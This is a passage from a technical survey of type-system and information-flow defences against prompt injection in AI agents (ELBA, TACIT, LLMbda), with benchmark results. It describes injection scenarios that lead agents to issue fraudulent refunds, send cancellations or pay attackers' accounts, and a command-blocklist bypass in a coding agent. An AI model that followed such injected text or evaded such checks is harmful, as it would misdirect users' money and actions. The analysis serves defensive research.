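### A wrapper that carries the taint at run time

`LiteralString` exists only during type checking. At run time the value is an ordinary string, and nothing stops one that got past the checker. Srinivasan and Bleaney thought a run-time check would be more robust, but left it out because it would mean changing one of Python's most basic types.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, proposed a way to do this without changing the language. A class called `TaintedString` would wrap a string with a record of where it came from and copy that record to the results of string operations. A check before each tool call would raise an exception if an argument came from an untrusted source and had not passed through a sanitizer. The April 2026 proposal was still a design sketch in its July revision, with no implementation or test results.

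Munirathinam calls the wrapper formally weaker than static analysis but more practical, because it doesn't require analyzing the whole program. It would also catch untrusted text that the checker had typed as `Any`. But it works only if every operation on the text preserves it. A Python format string joins its parts into an ordinary string, so `f"Product: {product}"` would drop the record, much as CaMeL drops the label in the same expression. Passing the text through a database or a model call would also drop the record, unless the developer reattached it afterward.

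As designed, the wrapper would not protect the support assistant's system message, because Munirathinam labels system-prompt data as trusted and checks the arguments of tool calls. A developer would have to add a second check inside `call_model` that rejects a system message with a tainted part. That check would stop Paths 1 and 2 if the record survived, but not Path 5.

### Requiring the agent's programs to type-check

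In Python, a function typed as taking a string and returning a string may also send an email, because Python's types don't describe side effects. In Haskell, a *pure* functional language, side effects appear in a function's type. A program of type `IO a` may perform any input or output before it produces a value of type `a`, and a library can define narrower types that permit only certain operations.

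Zhou and colleagues use this in Language-Based Agent Control (LBAC), introduced in May 2026. The developer writes the application in Haskell, and the agent acts by writing Haskell too. Where the developer's code calls the agent, it specifies the type of program it expects. The model writes an expression, the compiler checks it against that type, and the application runs it only if the check succeeds. Otherwise the model receives the compiler's error message and tries again. The researchers first called their system TypeGuard, but the November 2026 version of the paper calls it ELBA.

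An agent call has the type

agentₜⁿ : Defs → Prompt → Option t

`Defs` is the set of functions that the agent's program may use, and `t` is the program's required type. The call returns nothing if the model fails to produce a program of that type. The program may call further agents, and `n` limits how deeply these calls can nest.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs with agent calls. For a program with one such call, they replace the call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the types of its answer and runs it. The result is an ordinary program of the same type that makes the same tool calls, so the guarantee applies to it. If the model's answer contains further agent calls, each has a smaller n, and the same argument works by induction down to n = 0, where a call returns nothing.

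The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker fully controls the model. Training a model against injected instructions cannot offer this. The guarantee covers only what the types express, and it assumes that nothing bypasses them. Haskell has functions such as `unsafePerformIO` that hide a side effect from the type, so the agent may use only the standard basic library and the functions the developer lists.

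### Citations that can only come from DBLP

In the researchers' bibliography example, an agent writes a file of citations for a topic in computer science. Models sometimes invent details such as a paper's identifier, so the policy is that everything the agent writes to disk must come from DBLP, a public database of computer science publications. A simplified library for this might have two functions:

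```haskell
search :: String  -> BibIO [Trusted]
write  :: Trusted -> BibIO ()
```

`BibIO` is a narrower version of `IO`, and an agent that has to return a `BibIO` program can use no other kind of output. `write` accepts only a value of type `Trusted`. The library keeps the constructor of this type hidden, so the agent's code can't turn a string into a `Trusted` value and can only get one from `search`. The compiler accepts the first of these programs and rejects the second:

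```haskell
good = do
  entries <- search "information flow"
  mapM_ write entries

bad = write "D. Denning, 1975"     -- error: String is not Trusted
```

Srinivasan and Bleaney considered a similar approach for Python, using a separate type called `SafeSQL`, but rejected it because any developer could wrap a visitor's text in it. Developers have misused a wrapper of this kind, `mark_safe`, in the web framework Django. Hiding the constructor prevents the agent from wrapping text itself, though whoever writes the library can still misuse the constructor.

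Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with an ordinary agent that had a web search tool on 100 topics. Both used Claude Sonnet 5. They counted a citation as wrong if its authors, year or identifier was incorrect.

| Agent | Citations written | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with web search | 1,002 | 19 |
| ELBA | 925 | 0 |

The ordinary agent's error rate was already below 2 per cent, so the gain in accuracy is small. The difference in input tokens is larger. The ordinary agent used about 65 times as many, probably because it read the search results that ELBA's programs handle as data. The type guarantees only where a citation came from, so an irrelevant paper or an error in DBLP itself would pass.

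Some policies need a check while the program runs. In another example, an agent may use files only inside one folder. It receives a `Path` for that folder and can narrow it to a file inside. `readRIO "/etc/passwd"` doesn't compile, because its argument is a string rather than a `Path`. But `root // "../../etc/passwd"` has the right type even though it points outside the folder, so the `//` function works out the real location at run time and rejects it. Zhou and colleagues prefer this to matching shell commands against patterns, the method coding agents often use. In March 2026, users of Claude Code could bypass its list of forbidden commands by joining two commands with `&&`, because the program compared only the first with the list.

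### Labels that LIO checks while the program runs

For information-flow control, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO keeps one *current label* for the whole computation, which covers the confidentiality and integrity of everything the computation has read so far. This is like FIDES's label for the conversation, but it applies to program code as well. In the researchers' example, a program fetches a web page and then tries to write to the user:

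```haskell
badWrite = do
  content <- httpGet "http://phony.com/data"
  writeToUser content     -- error when the program runs
```

After the first line, the current label records that `phony.com` has influenced the computation. Writing to the user requires higher integrity, so LIO raises an error at run time. The compiler accepts `badWrite` because its type guarantees only that every effect goes through LIO. A program can therefore fail after earlier tool calls have changed something.

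If the developer wrote the support assistant with LIO, the labels would cover `start_session` too. On Path 2, loading the customer's note would lower the integrity of the current label before the agent started, so a later call to `issue_refund` would fail, whereas FIDES would allow it. LIO should also catch Path 5. The program has to read the email before it can test for the word "refund", and from then on everything it does has the email's label, whichever branch it takes. Fenton's counterexample fails for the same reason, since skipping an assignment doesn't restore the label.

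As with FIDES, such an assistant would be safe but unable to do its job. LIO addresses this with a function called `toLabeled`, which runs part of the program separately, lets the label change only there, and returns the result in a sealed `Labeled` value. The main program can pass this value on without changing its current label, but opening the value changes that label. If the part run separately is a call to another agent, this works much like the dual-LLM pattern, except that the second agent can have tools, because LIO checks each of its tool calls against that agent's label.

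Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise an external email and send the summary to someone on Slack. The email's web address comes from untrusted text. A second agent, inside `toLabeled`, fetches the email and drafts the message. The first agent then calls

```haskell
sendDM :: User -> Labeled DCLabel Message -> DC ()
```

`DC` marks a computation that LIO controls. `sendDM` first checks that the current label is still untainted, because otherwise an outsider might have chosen the recipient. It then uses its own privilege to open the message and send it. This is an endorsement the developer wrote into the tool. An attacker can still influence the message's contents, as with Ana's summary in FIDES.

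### AgentDojo results

In the first version, Zhou and colleagues tested TypeGuard with GPT-5.4 on the 21 Slack tasks in AgentDojo. TypeGuard completed 15 tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 15 without and 7 with. Both resisted all 105 combinations of task and injection under each of two attacks.

The November version covers three attacks and four models. ELBA again fails many tasks because of its policies, although it does somewhat better than TypeGuard did. The last three columns show tasks completed with policies on during an attack.

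| Model | No policies, of 21 | With policies, of 21 | Direct attack, of 105 | "Important instructions", of 105 | Tool instructions, of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 52 | 51 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 49 | 47 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 10 | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 43 | 46 | 40 |

Enforcing policies reduced the number of tasks ELBA completed by 6 to 8 per model, compared with 9 to 12 for CaMeL. Under attack, ELBA completed between 40 and 52 of the 105 cases and CaMeL between 22 and 30. An ELBA agent can read some data and then write its next program, whereas CaMeL has to plan everything in advance. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to this difference, but working this way is slower, and ELBA ran about three times as long. The size of the gain is uncertain because all the attacked cases reuse the same 21 tasks.

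Most of the remaining losses are probably unavoidable for any system with these policies because, as in CaMeL's banking tests, many requests conflict with the policy itself. An example is a request to forward the contents of an untrusted channel to a person mentioned in it.

The 105 out of 105 result is weak evidence for the policies, because ELBA also resisted every one of these attacks with policies switched off. That resistance came mostly from the models, since ELBA's agents read untrusted text before they write code, and without policies only the model's own judgment stops them from following it.

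A harder adversarial test does show a difference. Zhou and colleagues ran the 105 cases seven times for each model:

| Model | Injections resisted without policies | With policies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% |

AgentDojo counted 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies as successful attacks because the agent had opened a certain web page. The researchers reviewed all 29 and found no violation, since opening a fixed address reveals nothing and the policies would block any privileged action based on the page. In this test, agents completed 67 to 76 per cent of tasks without policies and 40 to 48 per cent with them.

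### Writing the whole application in Haskell

Models seem to write the language well enough. ELBA needed an average of 0.13 retries per run, and the model failed to produce a program that compiled within the limit in only 7 of 2,688 runs. Retries happen only after a compiler error, before any tool has run. The error depends on the program's text and not on what the tools return, so retrying does not create the leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's retry loop. The policies are also short, at two to six lines for each Slack tool.

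The people who build agents face a larger burden. LBAC can cover the developer's code as well as the agent's because both are written in one language whose types control side effects. But most agent programs, including the support assistant, are written in Python. To move the assistant to ELBA, its developer would have to rewrite it in Haskell and write typed wrappers for the database, the mailbox and the courier company's server. TACIT, a similar system, uses Scala, so moving to it would require the same kind of rewrite.

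The guarantee also depends on the wrappers that connect AgentDojo's Python tools to Zhou and colleagues' Haskell program. The compiler can't check what a Python tool does, and a wrapper that labels customers' notes as trusted would bring Path 2 back.

A team could save work by keeping `start_session` in Python and writing only the agent loop in Haskell. The finished prompt would then reach ELBA as a plain string, just as it reaches FIDES.

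## TACIT: capability types in Scala for code that agents write

TACIT checks only the code that a model writes, so the rest of the agent can stay in Python. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues introduced it in March 2026 in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* and published the work at the ACM conference CAIS '26 as *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*. TACIT runs as an MCP server. It receives Scala code from an agent such as Claude Code and runs it only if the Scala 3 compiler accepts it. The support assistant's developer would have to write Scala wrappers for its tools, but would need to rewrite `start_session` in Scala only if they wanted the same checks to cover it.

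### Object capabilities and capture checking

In most languages, any line of code can open a file or contact a server. In the *object-capability* model, code can do this only through a *capability*, an unforgeable value in the program, such as a handle for one folder. A function that never receives the handle can't reach the folder. (This is not the metadata that CaMeL calls a capability.)

To find out what such a program can do, a developer has to work out which functions hold which handles. Mark S. Miller, a leading researcher on object capabilities, observed in a mailing-list discussion of the Scala work (Karp, 2026, *Scala 3 capabilities*) that developers mostly rely on intuition and tests for this. He considers that unreliable because it misses dangers nobody has thought of.

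*Capture checking*, an experimental feature of Scala 3, gives the job to the compiler. It builds on a formal calculus by Boruch-Gruszecki and Odersky in which a value's type records the variables it captures. A function's type therefore lists the capabilities it can use:

| Type | What the function can use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | no capabilities, so it is pure |
| `String ->{f} Unit` | the file `f` |
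| `String ->{f, net} Unit` | the file `f` and the network connection `net` |
| `String => Unit` | any capability |

All four functions take a string and return nothing (`Unit`). These lists name the resources a function may use, whereas Haskell's `IO` type shows only that it may have side effects. A program can use a function with a shorter list wherever it allows one with a longer list, but not the reverse. According to Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview*, mutable variables are also capabilities, so a function that changes a variable defined outside it is not pure.

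The lists also limit how long a capability lasts. A TACIT program gets access to a folder by calling `requestFileSystem` with a block of code, and the access ends with the block. If the block returns a function that would read a file later, the compiler rejects the program because the function's type lists a capability that does not exist outside the block.

### The Classified container

TACIT puts the contents of protected files in a sealed container. Its main operation is `map`:

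```scala
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The agent's code can't take the contents out. It can only give `map` a function, which `map` applies to the contents before sealing the result again. The thin arrow in `T -> U` means that the function must be pure. The compiler accepts the first use of `map` below and rejects the second:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
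  val key = readClassified("secrets/github.txt")

  key.map { k => k.trim }                      // accepted
  key.map { k => println("The key is " + k) }  // rejected
}
```

TACIT's `println` needs a capability for input and output, because whatever it prints goes back into the model's conversation. The compiler reports the mismatch like this:

```
Found:    (k: String) ->{x$1} Unit
Required: String -> Unit
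```

Both types take a string and return nothing. They differ only in the capture list, where `x$1` is the compiler's name for the input-output capability.

The same rule blocks the kind of implicit flow that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. A version of their bank-balance program might begin like this:

```scala
var rich = true
balance.map { b => if b < 1000 then rich = false }   // rejected
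```

The function changes `rich`, so its type is `Int ->{rich} Unit`, which isn't pure. The program can't test the balance outside `map` either, because it has only the sealed container there.

To work with text it can't read, the agent uses a second, trusted model, which may run on the user's computer. The function `chat` sends this model a sealed string and returns a sealed answer. This is a form of the dual-LLM pattern in which the compiler enforces the separation. If the agent prints a sealed summary, its own conversation receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the text through a separate channel.

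If an agent's work requires it to read a private file and contact the company that runs its model, a sandbox has to allow both, and it can't then stop the file's contents from going to that company.

One limitation is that the agent must write the function for `map` before anyone has seen the contents. In May, the same group proposed a way round this in *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The function can call a trusted local model, which reads the contents and writes more code to process them. The compiler checks the new code under the same rule, so that code can't use any capabilities either.

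### Safe mode and the trusted parts

The guarantee requires three properties of the language and its libraries. *Capability safety* means that code can't forge a capability or hide one from its type. *Capability completeness* means that every effect that matters for safety needs a capability, except those the system contains at run time. If one library function could send data without a capability, the compiler would treat a leak as pure. *Local purity* means that a type can restrict a computation to certain capabilities, or to none, as `map` does.

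Ordinary Scala has casts and other features that can hide a capability. Mazur, in *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*, announced an experimental *safe mode* for agent-generated and other untrusted code. Scala's *Safe Mode* lists six restrictions:

- The code can't use unchecked casts or pattern matches.
- It can't use the features in Scala's `caps.unsafe` module.
- It can't use annotations that switch off checks.
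- It can't use reflection, which looks up parts of a program by name at run time.
- The compiler must track all capabilities, including changes to variables.
- The code can call global library objects only if they are safe themselves.

A developer can declare a library safe by marking it `@assumeSafe`. This is similar to an endorsement, because the compiler accepts the declaration without checking it. Agent code can't use `@assumeSafe`.

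Safe mode allows exceptions because almost any operation can fail. A function passed to `map` could therefore reveal something about a secret by failing on certain contents. TACIT handles this by catching the exception at run time and turning it into an ordinary value, which the program can seal.

In March 2026, TACIT used a validator that searches the agent's code for forbidden patterns, according to the project's README, lampepfl's *TACIT*. It did not yet use the compiler's safe mode. Searching for patterns is weaker than safe mode, as AnyNode's blacklist showed. The README also recommends switching off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and web access. If they stay on, the model can avoid Scala altogether.

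The user has to trust the compiler, the capability library, the program that runs the compiled code, and any local model, but not the main model, the code it writes or anything it reads. The underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that safe mode ensures capability safety and local purity.

### Planted secrets

To test secrecy, Odersky and colleagues put API keys, a database and internal documents in a protected folder of a sample software project. They combined each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injected attacks. In 11 further trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. They ran every trial with the secrets sealed and again with them as plain strings.

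| Model | Secrets | Leaks under injection, of 120 | Leaks on request, of 11 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | sealed | 0 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | plain | 0 | 2 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | sealed | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | plain | 3 | 8 | 88.3% |

The type system is supposed to guarantee that sealed secrets never leak, so the absence of leaks mainly shows that the implementation works. Even without this protection, the models resisted nearly all the injections. The benefit is clearer for direct requests, where MiniMax revealed plain secrets in 8 of 11 trials. Claude completed fewer tasks with plain secrets partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

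### Writing Scala instead of calling tools

Odersky and colleagues also checked whether agents do worse when they have to write typed Scala. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customer service conversations, and ran each task ten times. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
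|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 75.5 |

The agents did slightly better with Scala in every case. The researchers credit the compiler's error messages and the structured results that the tools return. At most 8 per cent of the programs needed a retry. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7 per cent with TACIT and 43.3 per cent with ordinary tools, a difference of five bugs.

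These results don't show how sealing data affects the agent's performance, because none of the airline or retail tools returns a `Classified` value. The agent could read everything, as it can with ordinary tool calls. The difference also may not be as small in other designs. In LACUNA, where the model's code also controls the agent's loop, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0 per cent of 392 τ²-bench tasks, 14 percentage points fewer than the 90.0 per cent it solved with ordinary tool calling, though Zhao and colleagues describe the two as "on par".

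### AgentDojo and the hotel review

For AgentDojo, Odersky and colleagues used `Classified` values to keep injected instructions from the main model. Tools that return text an outsider may have written, such as emails, files and reviews, put it in a `Classified` value even if it isn't secret. The main model never reads this text but writes a function that passes it to a second model, which has no tools. The result is also a `Classified` value.

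The paper reports results for 963 attacked cases with each of the two models below and compares them with published figures for CaMeL. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed. TACIT's percentages correspond to fractions of the attacked cases, such as 82 of 144 in banking, so they seem to measure utility under attack.

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
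|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 | 0 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 1 |

TACIT's single failure in 1,926 trials was in the travel suite. The user asked the agent to book a hotel whose reviews included an attacker's recommendation for another hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the answer contained the other hotel's name. Odersky and colleagues reasonably blame the benchmark's test, since their policy lets public reviews reach the user. The FIDES researchers excluded attacks of this kind from their count.

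With TACIT, o4-mini-high completed 28 percentage points fewer workspace tasks and 21 points fewer Slack tasks than with CaMeL. Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' task performance as comparable, which is generous for this model. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction* warns that sealing more data makes an agent less useful, because much of its value comes from reading emails, files and web pages.

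The clean security score depends on how the researchers wrote the tools. The signature of the banking tool `sendMoney` lists no capability, and the agent's instructions mention that side effects inside a function passed to `map` run immediately. The compiler therefore appears to accept a program like this:

```scala
readFile("bill.txt").map { bill =>
  val account = prompt("Which account should I pay?\n" + bill)
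  sendMoney(account, 98.70, "Bill", "2026-12-05")
}
```

If an attacker has changed the account number in the file, the money goes to the attacker. This is the same attack as the one on Bob's document, and sealing the file doesn't prevent it. If `sendMoney` required a capability, as it must under capability completeness, the compiler would reject the program. But then the agent couldn't pay any bill whose account number is in a sealed file, which is the same conflict that CaMeL's banking policy creates.

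### Harm within granted permissions

Odersky and colleagues say that TACIT doesn't stop untrusted text from influencing the agent. The compiler only limits what the influenced agent can do. Zhao and colleagues consider such influence unavoidable once untrusted text is in the prompt.

This gives TACIT an advantage over CaMeL and FIDES, because its guarantee doesn't require a trustworthy system message. Even if all five paths in `start_session` stay open and a customer takes full control of the model, the agent's code can't print a sealed bank balance or send it to a server.

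That is enough if every action the agent's capabilities allow is acceptable, whoever chose it. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent compares confidential contracts and can write only to one summary file. An injected instruction might make the agent spoil the summary, but it can't make the agent publish the contracts.

It isn't enough for the support assistant, which needs permission to issue refunds. Suppose that on Path 2 a customer's saved note says that company policy now requires a $900 refund on order 1042. The model believes the note and writes:

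```scala
issueRefund("1042", 900)
```

The compiler accepts the program because the developer has given the agent this function, both arguments have the right types, and no secret leaves the system. The types do not record that a customer chose the order and the amount. The airline tools in τ²-bench have the same weakness. `cancelReservation` takes any reservation number, and `sendCertificate` takes any customer and amount.

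Odersky and colleagues argue that an injection can do real harm only by sending private data to an unauthorised destination or by triggering a capability that the agent was not given. This claim is too strong, because the refund does real harm without doing either.

TACIT's standard file and network functions may also grant more access than a developer expects. The agent's code specifies the folder or network hosts to access, and the settings in the README include a list of protected paths but no list of permitted hosts. A hijacked agent could apparently request access to an attacker's server and send it any unprotected file. To prevent this, the developer can build a fixed list of hosts into the library, as VirtusLab suggests.

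A developer can narrow a permission such as `issueRefund` in several ways. Zhao and colleagues recommend granting capabilities only for the phase of work that needs them. Scala's documentation shows a mail function that asks the user before it sends anything. A refund function could ask the clerk in the same way, though Willison's doubts about frequent approval requests apply to it too. The developer could also borrow ELBA's hidden constructor and make `issueRefund` accept only an order that the clerk has selected.

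Odersky and colleagues list other limits of TACIT. It can't check whether an answer is correct. A program could still leak a bit of a secret through how long it takes to run. If the agent is allowed to start external programs, the compiler can't check what they do, so the researchers recommend a sandbox as well.

TACIT also can't show a developer which untrusted string reached the system prompt, because the Python code has already built the prompt by the time the model writes any Scala. If the developer rewrote `start_session` in Scala and sealed the customer's note, joining the note to `BASE` would insert only `Classified(****)`, so the model would have to handle the case without reading the note.

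## LLMbda: an agent language with a proof about its information flow

CaMeL, FIDES and ELBA all rely on software to apply their label rules, and a mistake in that software can void the guarantee, as CaMeL's handling of interpolated strings does. Garby, Gordon and Sands therefore designed LLMbda, a language with a proof about its information flow, which they introduced in February 2026 and revised in July. LLMbda is a *lambda calculus*, a minimal programming language made of functions and calls to them, with two additions: a label on every value and conversations with a model. They wrote the interpreter and the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

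### Conversations as part of the language

An LLMbda program has a current conversation, and four operations act on it:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `send e` | adds the value of `e` to the conversation |
| `recv` | samples a reply from the model, adds it to the conversation and evaluates it as code |
| `fork e` | runs `e`, then restores the conversation to what it was before |
| `clear` | empties the conversation |

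The shorthand `@e` sends `e` and receives the reply. A reply can be a plain value, such as a number, or a function that the program then calls.

Labels are again sets of U (untrusted) and S (secret), so the empty set {} means trusted and public. The conversation has a single label, an upper bound on the labels of everything the program has sent. If a program sends a record with one untrusted field, the whole message counts as untrusted. `recv` evaluates the reply under the conversation's label, so everything the model's code computes has at least that label. Garby and colleagues prove that this holds for any code the model might write.

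With `fork` and `clear`, the separation at the heart of the dual-LLM pattern becomes a short function:

```
let quarantine = \prompt.
  let pair = fork (let _ = clear in @prompt) in
  pair.[1]
```

The backslash introduces a function's parameter. `fork` sets the main conversation aside, `clear` gives the model an empty one, and `@prompt` sends the prompt. When it ends, `fork` restores the main conversation without the prompt or the reply. If the prompt contained an email labelled U, the reply is also labelled U, but the main conversation stays trusted.

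In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants to send a meeting reminder, but the last email contains an injected postscript with instructions to send a cancellation instead. An ordinary tool-calling loop written in LLMbda and running GPT-4o sent the cancellation. Another LLMbda program, which had the model write its plan before reading the email and passed the email only to `quarantine`, sent the reminder. The subject and body were trusted because the planner had written them. The recipient's address came from the email and kept its U label, but the mail tool's policy allowed that.

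### Path 5 and the branch that does not run

On Path 5, an email decides whether the prompt includes `REFUND` or `GENERAL`. In LLMbda, with `contains` as a text search that the developer supplies, the code might look like this:

```
let block = if contains email "refund" then REFUND else GENERAL in
send (BASE + block)
```

The email has the label U, so the condition does too. LLMbda treats `if` as a choice between two functions, one for each branch. The chosen function inherits the condition's label, and its body runs under that label. The developer wrote both `REFUND` and `GENERAL`, but whichever one the branch returns has the label U. Joining it to `BASE` produces another string labelled U, and `send` then changes the conversation's label from {} to {U}.

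The program doesn't stop at that point, because LLMbda allows untrusted prompts. A developer who wants to require a trusted prompt can add `assert ["S"] (BASE + block)` before the `send`. This check accepts the labels {} and {S} and raises an error for anything untrusted. A tool such as `issue_refund` can contain the same kind of check.

Fenton's counterexample depends on a variable that keeps its trusted label when the program skips an assignment. LLMbda's variables never change after the program defines them, but the conversation does, so the same problem could arise there:

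```
let _ = send BASE in
if contains email "refund" then send REFUND else {}
```

LLMbda does not let code running under an untrusted condition change a trusted conversation. If the second `send` raised the conversation's label instead, an email that mentions a refund would make the conversation untrusted, but any other email would leave it trusted, even though its sender also determined that the second `send` didn't run. Under LLMbda's rule, the program stops with an error if the email mentions a refund and continues otherwise, so whether it stops still reveals one bit about the email.

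The rule prevents a program from calling even a quarantined model inside an untrusted branch while its main conversation is trusted, because `clear` changes the conversation too. The developer has to make such calls before the branch, or choose the text first and send it afterwards, as in the first version of Path 5.

### The main theorem

Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program without endorsements satisfies *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*. This means that if two runs start with inputs that look the same to an observer, the observer sees each result with the same probability in both. The hidden data may still affect whether the program finishes. For the support assistant, the observer would see only trusted values, and the hidden data would be outsiders' text.

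In symbols, an observer at label m sees every value whose label may flow to m. Two conversations or programs that look the same to this observer are related by ~ₘ. The expression ⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ₘ stands for the probabilities of the results that the observer can tell apart when program e starts with conversation C and pc is the label of the current branch. The theorem says that, for every m,

C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁  ⇒  ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ.

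The sign ⌣ means *compatible*. Two sets of probabilities μ and ν are compatible if there is a third set, ω, that adds up to at most 1 and is at least as large as each of them for every result.

Suppose a program asks the model to flip a fair coin. It stops with an error if the coin lands heads and the email mentions a refund, and otherwise it returns the result.

| Email | Returns heads | Returns tails | Stops |
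|---|---|---|---|
| no mention of a refund | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| mentions a refund | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These rows are compatible because ω can be 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. If the refund email instead gave heads with probability 0.8 and tails with probability 0.2, ω would need to be at least 0.8 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Those add up to more than 1, so the theorem rules that program out.

Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found that definition incorrect. The coin program shows why it is too strict. Among finished runs, the program always gives tails with the refund email and gives tails half the time with the other email, even though the email's only effect is to stop some runs.

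"Termination-insensitive" therefore concedes that hidden data can affect whether a program finishes, and a run that a policy check stops counts as unfinished. The researchers also bound this leak:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|  ≤  (probability that μ stops + probability that ν stops) / 2.

Both sides are 0.25 for the coin program. If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities are equal. But someone who can restart a program many times can learn something from each run that stops.

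"Probabilistic" means the theorem compares the probabilities of results rather than the results of individual runs. It considers only final results, so it doesn't cover information that leaks through running time.

The proof uses a second version of the language's rules that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes invisible to the observer, and returns an empty value instead. This version never uses hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities for both starting points. A program also finishes at least as often under these rules as under the original ones, so the probabilities they give can serve as ω.

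### Endorsement and the second theorem

LLMbda's `endorse` operation changes a value's integrity label. On Path 5, the developer might ask `quarantine` to sort the email into one of two categories, then endorse the answer with this function:

```
let bounded_endorse = \v.
  let dom = ["refund", "general"] in
  let w = endorse [] v in
  if any (\x. x == w) dom then w else v
```

The function returns the trusted copy `w` if it is on the list, and otherwise the original `v`, which is still untrusted. The sender of the email can influence at most one bit. The function must endorse `v` before testing it, because testing `v` first would make the branch untrusted, and an endorsement inside an untrusted branch has no effect.

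That last rule also limits what an attacker can do with `endorse`. If the model writes code after reading an untrusted email, the code runs under the label U, and the result of any endorsement in it stays untrusted. The protection fails if the program endorses the email's text before the model reads it, because the model's code then runs as trusted. Garby and colleagues offer a stricter wrapper that marks every endorsed value and stops the program if it tries to endorse the same value again.

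Once a program endorses something, the main theorem no longer holds for integrity. The second theorem shows that it still holds for secrecy. If I(m) means that observer m sees values whatever their integrity label, then

I(m)  ⇒  the main theorem holds at m, even with endorsements.

A developer who wrongly endorses a customer's note may cause an unwarranted refund, but the endorsement can't remove the secret label from another customer's bank balance. This is useful, but it doesn't settle how much an outsider can still control after an endorsement, which is the most important question for prompt injection.

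Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, answer a version of that question for an agent's stored memory. Their agent sees untrusted entries only as opaque names until a user or a checking model approves the exact text. They prove in Lean that if two runs have the same trusted inputs and random choices, then

DT(run 1) = DT(run 2)  ⇒  Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2).

DT is the record of everything the approval screen displayed and every decision made there, and Beh is everything the agent did. Hidden memory can therefore influence the agent only through what the screen showed. On Path 3, the stored summary of a stranger's web page would have to pass through that screen before the model could read it. An approval covers one exact value and one tool, but it isn't limited to a particular task or date, so the agent can reuse an approved account number for a different payment.

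### What the Lean proofs cover

LLMbda's interpreter is itself a Lean function, so theorems can apply directly to the program that runs, rather than only to a mathematical description of the language, as is often the case. A third theorem connects the interpreter to the probabilities in the main theorem. Garby and colleagues believe the interpreter is the first program for running agents whose executable is the subject of machine-checked security theorems. *Containment Verification* also has a machine-checked proof about an agent framework, but it proves a different property, that the framework enforces a policy at its boundary whatever action the model picks.

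LLMbda's theorems make no assumption about the model's honesty or skill. They do assume that the probabilities of its replies depend only on the current conversation, which would be false if a provider adjusted replies to a user's earlier sessions. The network request to the provider is ordinary unverified code, which the proofs represent as an unknown function.

The treatment of tools is a bigger simplification, because the theorems assume that all data sources are part of the program. For the benchmark, Garby and colleagues wrote the bank's tools in LLMbda as functions that take the state of the simulated world and return a new one. The proof would not cover a real payment service. The developer also has to label each source correctly and put checks in the tools that need them, because the proof doesn't establish that a label is true.

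If the developer wrote `start_session` in LLMbda and labelled its inputs, the labels would reach the prompt on all five paths. But a finished prompt passed in from Python would count as trusted, as in FIDES.

### Randori on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda to find out whether an agent can do useful work under such strict rules. Like CaMeL, Randori has a model write a plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Plans often need several attempts, and an error message from a failed attempt can carry untrusted data back to the planner. Randori avoids this by first testing plans on invented data. In practice mode, `read_file` always returns the same placeholder text and `send_money` changes nothing, so the planner can safely see the errors. The planner then writes a final plan, which runs once on the real data.

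The planner may include endorsements. A simplified plan for paying a bill might be:

```
let bill = read_file "bill.txt" state in
let account = quarantine ("Which account should I pay? " + bill) in
send_money (endorse clean account) 98.70 "Bill" "2026-12-05" state
```

`send_money` requires a trusted recipient, and without `endorse` the call would fail.

The researchers ran the 16 tasks of AgentDojo's banking suite three times without attacks, then three times with each of nine attacks. They repeated the test for two of the three models with `endorse` removed from the language.

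| Model | Endorsement | Tasks completed, no attack (of 48) | Tasks completed under attack (of 432) | Successful attacks (of 432) |
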